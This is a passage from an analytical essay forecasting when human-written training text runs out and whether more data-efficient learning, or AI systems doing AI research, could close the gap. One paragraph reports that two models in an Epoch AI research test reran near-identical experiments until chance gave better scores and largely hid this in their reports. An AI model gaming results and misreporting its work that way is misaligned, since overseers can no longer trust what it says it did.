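The fivefold rate is Epoch AI's estimate for leading language models since 2020, with a range of four to six. The slowest rate comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A company can increase its computing power faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

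None of these figures measures pretraining compute alone, and it may have grown more slowly than the rest. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in its growth partly to a shortage of chips and partly to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. If pretraining compute stayed flat, demand for text would stop growing too, and the stock could last indefinitely.

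The growth rate of the web matters much less. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing on over a third of the pages added to the web since ChatGPT came out. If this means human-written text grows by 2% a year instead of 3%, the stock would run out about two weeks earlier. At 10% growth, it would last about four months longer.

A decline in particular kinds of text could matter more than their share of the total suggests. Monthly questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell from over 200,000 to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026). The site is tiny compared with the web, but a model can't learn how to fix a new program from answers written ten years ago.

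### Required and measured rates

Under the square-root conversion, the threefold yearly compute saving from Ho and colleagues becomes a data saving of about 1.7-fold. That is less than the 1.94-fold needed if compute grows fourfold a year, but more than the 1.5-fold needed if it grows 2.5-fold. Ho's best guess of a tenfold compute saving, or 3.2-fold for data, would be enough in every row of the table. The estimate from Gundlach and colleagues for small budgets, 1.2-fold, would not be enough in any row.

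Improving data efficiency at the required rate would make up for the missing text, but overall progress could still slow. Until now, developers have increased their training text about 1.94-fold a year while also learning more from each token. To match both gains without more text, the data saving would have to rise from 1.73-fold a year to 1.73 × 1.94, or about 3.4-fold.

Whether models match human data efficiency before the text runs out depends heavily on how developers use more efficient methods. So far they have used them to train better models on ever larger datasets. If that continues, a stock of 300 trillion tokens will last about three years, whatever the rate of progress. To close a 10-fold gap in that time, the data needed for a given performance would have to fall about 2.1-fold a year. It would have to fall about 10-fold a year for a 1,000-fold gap and about 44-fold a year for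 a 100,000-fold gap.

Only the first of these is within the range of the main estimates. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) gives one of the highest estimates of progress, a 60-fold yearly saving in compute. That converts to about a 7.7-fold yearly saving in data. Even at that rate, closing the 100,000-fold gap would take five or six years.

Alternatively, developers could use each improvement to train on less text. Demand would then grow each year by a factor of 2 divided by the yearly data saving. In the next table, both periods start at the same time, with a 40-trillion-token training set, a 300-trillion-token stock and compute growing fourfold a year.

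| Source of the rate | Data saving per year | Years the stock lasts | Years to close a 10-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap | 100,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small budgets | 1.2-fold | 4 | 15 | 46 | 77 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest budgets | 1.4-fold | 7 | 6 | 19 | 31 |
| Ho and colleagues | 1.7-fold | 18 | 4 | 13 | 21 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 1.9-fold | 54 | 4 | 11 | 18 |
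| Ho's best guess | 3.2-fold | No limit | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The gap would close just as the text runs out at a data saving of about 1.42-fold a year for a 10-fold gap, 1.67-fold for a 1,000-fold gap and 1.76-fold for a 100,000-fold gap. If progress is slower than that, the text runs out first. The middle estimates are so close to these thresholds that the order is uncertain even under this favourable assumption. If developers keep using their gains to build better models, the text will almost certainly run out before a gap of 1,000-fold or more closes.

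### Why the text would run out gradually

As good text becomes scarce, developers can accept worse pages, repeat good ones more often and look for text elsewhere, so they won't run out suddenly. But when demand doubles every year, doubling the stock delays the shortage by only about a year.

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of training on the same text more than once, so adding that benefit again would count it twice. Villalobos and colleagues capped the effect at fivefold because larger gains required many inefficient passes, but the experiments they relied on suggested it could reach 15-fold. Using that higher value would add at most about a year and eight months before the text runs out.

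Much more human-written text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens and messaging apps such as WhatsApp hold another quadrillion. Using both would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy, and the text is split among competing companies.

Printed books add more to the quality of training data than to its quantity. AI companies have been buying old books in single orders of 1,000 to a million copies, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*. A million different books of 100,000 tokens each would contain 100 billion tokens. Adding them to the 300-trillion-token stock would delay its exhaustion by about four hours.

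Paying people to write wouldn't solve the problem either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day could produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Including text in other languages doesn't extend the estimate much, because the estimate already covers the whole indexed web. But the shortage arrives at different times for different languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If that share applies to tokens, the indexed web has fewer than 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering, while Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens.

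Images and video could add more, but estimates of how much differ. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens, and concluded that this was too little to prevent a shortage. A year later, *AI in 2030* suggested that such data could increase the public stock tenfold or more, enough for training sets to keep growing until 2030. A tenfold increase would delay the shortage by about three and a half years if a token of video were as useful as a token of text, but the experiments on learning language from images give little reason to expect that.

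Developers can also train a larger model on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that with 300 trillion tokens, this could help at most as much as a 100-fold increase in compute under compute-optimal training, before the gains level off. Such an increase would normally use 10 times as much text, so their estimate is close to the limit derived earlier for unlimited model size.

Post-training needs far less human-written text per unit of compute than pretraining does. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1 model used tens of millions of human-written tokens to produce trillions of generated ones. As developers move effort to post-training, compute growth becomes a worse guide to demand for human-written text. Synthetic text could also extend the supply, though how much depends on how it is made.

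### Would scarcity slow progress or speed it up?

One view is that scarcity would remove an important source of past gains. Better training text seems to explain much of the recent improvement in test scores, and developers found it partly by filtering larger crawls. Once the crawl stops growing, developers can only apply new filters to the same pages. Slowrun's organisers at Q Labs expect data to eventually become the limit on intelligence, because under current scaling laws data and compute have to grow in proportion. Some older efficiency gains may also have depended on growing scale, so further gains of that kind could slow at the same time.

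The opposite view is that developers have had little reason to economise on text. In their 2022 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues argued that unlabelled data had never been a constraint, so many easy improvements in data efficiency probably remained. In their 2024 summary, they added that leading developers spent far more on compute than on data. They expect that balance to reverse if data becomes the bottleneck, and the resulting research to succeed. Even so, polling at Epoch in 2022 gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

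The rapid gains in the Slowrun contest support the idea that easy improvements were available. Entrants use a lot of compute to save text, which makes little sense while text is plentiful but more sense when compute is growing and the supply of text is not. Kim and colleagues have tested their 5.17-fold saving in text only up to 1.6 billion tokens. If it held for trillions, it would cover about two and a half years of growing demand.

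Investors have started to fund companies working on this problem. According to startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*, the San Francisco research lab of that name raised $180 million in January 2026. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the company estimates people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. It is considering new training objectives and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's parameters. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation, which is seeking up to $1 billion to develop models that need much less training data.

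Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* predicts that data efficiency inspired by biology is likely to define the next wave of AI. Sequoia has invested in Flapping Airplanes, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence that the research will work. But the funding shows that some investors consider the problem valuable enough to pay for several years of research with no product.

The sums are still small compared with spending on compute. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, so Flapping Airplanes' $180 million would cover less than two days of them. The large developers may have bigger data-efficiency projects, but they don't publish what they spend on them.

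Developers can respond to a shortage of web text by finding substitutes for it, as well as by learning more from each page. They already buy experts' answers, build tasks with checkable answers and generate text with existing models. These substitutes could keep models improving for years without reducing the amount of text a new model needs to learn from scratch. The incentive to match human data efficiency would be strongest if the substitutes stopped working well, or if developers wanted models to learn jobs for which little data of any kind exists.

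## Could new research close the gap sooner, and does it need closing?

The projections so far assume that progress continues at past rates, so they leave out the possibility that researchers find a much better learning method. The human brain shows that learning from a few hundred million words is possible. People disagree about whether matching the brain's efficiency requires an undiscovered algorithm or an expensive combination of known ones, and about whether AI systems could find the solution themselves.

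### The case for an undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes thinks the brain uses an undiscovered kind of learning algorithm that needs far less computation than current models. He guesses that AI with human-level ability and speed could run on one gaming graphics card, and even be trained on it from scratch.

Part of his evidence is that no known general algorithm can learn to drive the way a teenager does. He also points out that people plan with an internal model of the world, something current language models do poorly or not at all.

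Byrnes's low estimate of the computing needed comes mostly from what he thinks the brain computes, not from its data efficiency. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, 800 times as much. If Byrnes is right, the brain's size explains little of its efficiency. But his figure is for information that can't be compressed further, and a model's parameters can probably be compressed too.

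Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 operations. A graphics card that does 10^14 operations a second would need about 320 years for that, so Byrnes's guess is right only if the brain does much less useful computation than Forethought assumes. But 10^24 operations is only a 500th of Grok 4's training compute. People therefore seem to learn with less computation as well as less data, which supports Byrnes.

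The brain uses more computation per token of language, however, than a large training run. Its 10^24 operations, spread over 200 million tokens, come to 5 × 10^15 per token. A compute-optimal run with Grok 4's compute would use about 1.2 × 10^13 per token, roughly 400 times less. Much of the brain's computation goes to seeing and moving, but the difference still fits the view that people need less data because they do more computation on each piece of it.

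### Known methods at a higher cost

The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* takes that view, arguing that most of the apparent gap comes from unfair comparisons, such as setting people with years of experience against networks that start from random parameters. It argues that developers could mostly close the rest with familiar methods, including world models, replay of past experience and learning that continues after deployment. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts the results of an action, so a system can practise in imagined situations instead of real ones.

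The best evidence that new research could close the gap sooner comes from games. EfficientZero V2 combines a world model with planning and reuses old experience. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline. Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the game during training. It outperformed earlier methods that used 100 times as much data.

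These systems still have large weaknesses. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games, and in Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100, while people scored about 70,000. The essay attributes such gaps mainly to people's prior knowledge of where to look. Rewarding a system for finding something new also helps. Agent57, which was trained this way, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, though it used far more than two hours of play.

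Nobody has built a world model that covers the range of tasks language models handle. For programming, developers have little reason to, because running the real program takes less compute and is more accurate than predicting its output with a model. Driving is harder for the essay to explain, because Waymo and Tesla already train their systems inside learned simulators, yet they still use far more driving data than a teenager does. The essay attributes this to the small computers in cars, but Byrnes rejects that explanation.

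Byrnes and the essay both describe learning with a world model as an important missing piece, but they disagree mainly about how much computation it requires. The essay predicts that each real example will need more computation, and estimates that training human-level AI will take at least 1,000 times more than the best gaming card can provide. If so, the remaining gap will close as developers become able to afford these methods at scale. Byrnes's view implies that a single discovery could close it suddenly, with little warning from past trends.

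### AI researchers that learn slowly

AI systems might themselves discover how to close the gap. Dwarkesh Patel describes this as the leading developers' plan, but asks whether systems without human data efficiency can solve the remaining research problems. In a September 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that they can.

Davidson starts from the point where a company's AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. He expects the AI systems to get there through speed, numbers and broad knowledge, while still needing much more data than people to learn a new skill. Together, the two groups might progress about ten times as fast as people alone. Better AI could then produce still better AI without waiting for more chips, which Davidson calls a software intelligence explosion.

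Davidson sees several ways for these systems to improve data efficiency. They could find better training algorithms or entirely new approaches, make in-context learning more powerful, or generate more useful practice from a little real data. They could also develop methods on some digital tasks, test them on very different ones, and keep those that transfer. He thinks this would work because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained models do. For example, a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game.

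The weakness in this plan is what Davidson calls the "paradigm tax". Current models understand the transformer because they have read millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, the next model might have only a few AI-written papers to learn from. A person could learn the new technique from those papers, but a model that needs more data might not. AI systems could therefore fall behind people on techniques that AI invents, even if they match people on existing ones.

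To do this extra work, developers could have AI write a large and varied body of examples, or they could improve how models learn. Davidson thinks the work would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose three stages of progress would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If the extra work makes each stage 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still half as long as the one before.

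That conclusion depends on the tax staying about the same. The first inventions may be similar enough to current methods for human writing to help, but later ones may not be. The tax would also be high for a radically new learning algorithm, the kind of invention that would eventually remove the tax.

Davidson also concedes that developers currently improve their training data partly by paying human experts, and that it will be harder for AI to produce data better than any expert's. He says a shortage of suitable data could significantly delay when AI matches human researchers. He is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human data efficiency, because it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language models has improved.

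Davidson's most serious concession concerns the gains that grow with compute, such as those Gundlach and colleagues found. Progress accelerates only if r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort, is above 1. If software progress would be only half as fast with training compute held constant, r would halve, for example from 1.6 to 0.8. Davidson says this could very plausibly block the explosion, though he classes it as a shortage of compute rather than data.

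### How well AI does AI research

AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached these conclusions.

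Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more compute for experiments, and puts AI's own share below half. He uses a model in which

software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If labour and compute both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%.

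Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But METR measured general capability, which developers can improve with more data. No one has shown that data efficiency has also improved twice as fast. If it did, the central projection would fall from 21 years to about 10.

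*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a narrower skill: choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Models and 24 human experts were given eight research tasks, including pretraining language models and selecting their training text. A separate coding agent ran every experiment, so programming ability mattered less. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). That is roughly equivalent to matching the expert's 40-hour result in 17 hours.

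This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Closing the data gap probably depends more on how good the best method found is than on how quickly a researcher finds a decent one.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality. Every structural component in them already appeared in the published literature. The same was true of the human submissions, 72% of which combined published components without changing them. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power for anyone to invent much.

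Models did worse without a clear score to optimize. On four tasks, hiding the scoring method cut the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant and the experts had not tried the tasks with the scoring hidden. This may be less of a problem for research on data efficiency, where the goal can be as simple as the lowest loss from a fixed amount of text. Qiushi Engine, which narrowly led a BabyLM track in September 2026, had such a goal.

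Epoch AI's test comes closer to what Davidson's argument requires. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. The target was the improvement from a human-designed method that neither model had seen. That method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), uses written feedback such as error messages to teach a model why an attempt failed. Ordinary training on checkable tasks uses only the score, so the human-designed method gets more information from each attempt.

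Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores, and their reports largely hid this. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still fell short of its results. This suggests that they have difficulty carrying out new ideas as well as thinking of them.

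This evidence covers one method and two models that newer ones have already overtaken, so it is weak evidence about the next few years. As a small counterexample, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable added a new idea in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, while the earlier Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings.

Choosing which problems to work on is a separate skill. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The evidence supports Davidson's premise that slow learners can become productive researchers, but it doesn't yet show that they can invent a much more efficient way to learn. However, the Slowrun contest progressed rapidly, largely by combining known techniques. Current models are best at this kind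 of work, so AI could narrow the gap considerably without inventing anything as new as the transformer.

### Are slow learners generally intelligent?

Yarrow Bouchard argues in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) that the ability to learn quickly is what makes intelligence general. In Bouchard's view, a large collection of slowly learned skills can't replace that ability, because situations change and a person with a real skill can adapt.

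Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. It first imitated human games and then, by Bouchard's count, played itself for 60,000 years. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. The essay on dissolving the gap estimates 13,300 years of self-play, which lowers the ratio to about 580. Some leading players believe AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because opponents learned its weaknesses over repeated games, while it couldn't learn theirs.

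AlphaStar started with random parameters, so it is a poor guide to how trained models adapt. Recent models have matched people's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Bouchard also wrote that AI can't do research as people do if it can't adapt from a little data. TasteVal is evidence against that claim, at least for short, well-defined projects.

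Bouchard may still be right about what "general" should mean, but a system could do a large share of the world's work without meeting that definition.

### Spreading the cost of training

Patel accepts that models learn very inefficiently, but argues in his essay for Dwarkesh Podcast that this often doesn't matter commercially. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer would never repay the cost, since they could then work on only one project at a time. A model can use what it learned in billions of sessions. Automating a task makes financial sense when

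(cost of data and training) / (number of uses) + cost of running the model < cost of paying a person.

If teaching a model a skill costs $100 million, that adds 10 cents per use over a billion uses, but $100,000 per use over a thousand. If the cost fell in proportion to the data needed, a hundredfold improvement in data efficiency would cut the $100,000 to $1,000. Common tasks can therefore be worth automating with today's methods, while rare ones may have to wait for methods that need less data.

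The number of people who do a job also limits how much data exists. Suppose a job takes a person 2,000 hours to learn and a model needs 1,000 times as much experience. A thousand workers who each recorded 2,000 hours a year could supply it in one year. If the gap were 100,000-fold, a thousand workers would need a century, while 100,000 workers could do it in a year. Developers don't need to close the gap completely to automate common jobs, but even a much smaller gap could prevent them from automating specialised ones.

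Many jobs also include unusual problems that nobody can prepare for. Patel counts software engineering among these jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026, largely because AI makes them more productive.

### Where data stays scarce

Bouchard and Davidson give several examples of work for which developers can't easily buy or record enough data. The last column of the table below shows how human-level data efficiency would help.

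| Work | Why data is scarce | What human data efficiency would change |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy | Privacy prevents most recording | A few consenting patients might be enough |
| Private business or political negotiations | Participants keep them secret | A few shared cases might be enough |
| Operating obscure equipment | Few or no videos exist | A model could learn from an experienced operator |
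| A role that only one person holds | There is only one worker to observe | A model could shadow that person like an apprentice |
| A company's own procedures | Companies guard their records | One company's records might be enough |
| Newly invented research techniques | Nobody has written textbooks or tutorials | A model could learn from the first few papers |

If AI learned more efficiently, developers would need less data, but they would still need permission to use it. Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience per job to learn from. He concedes that many companies might refuse because their data sets them apart from competitors. Developers could offer to pay more than the data is worth to the company, or train a model that only that company can use. He expects competition to overcome most of the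 resistance, and guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

Money and permission can't solve the problem for work that changes quickly, because old examples go out of date. If a task produces 100 examples a month and its rules change once a year, there are never more than 1,200 current examples. A model that needs 10,000 would always have to train on examples that follow outdated rules.
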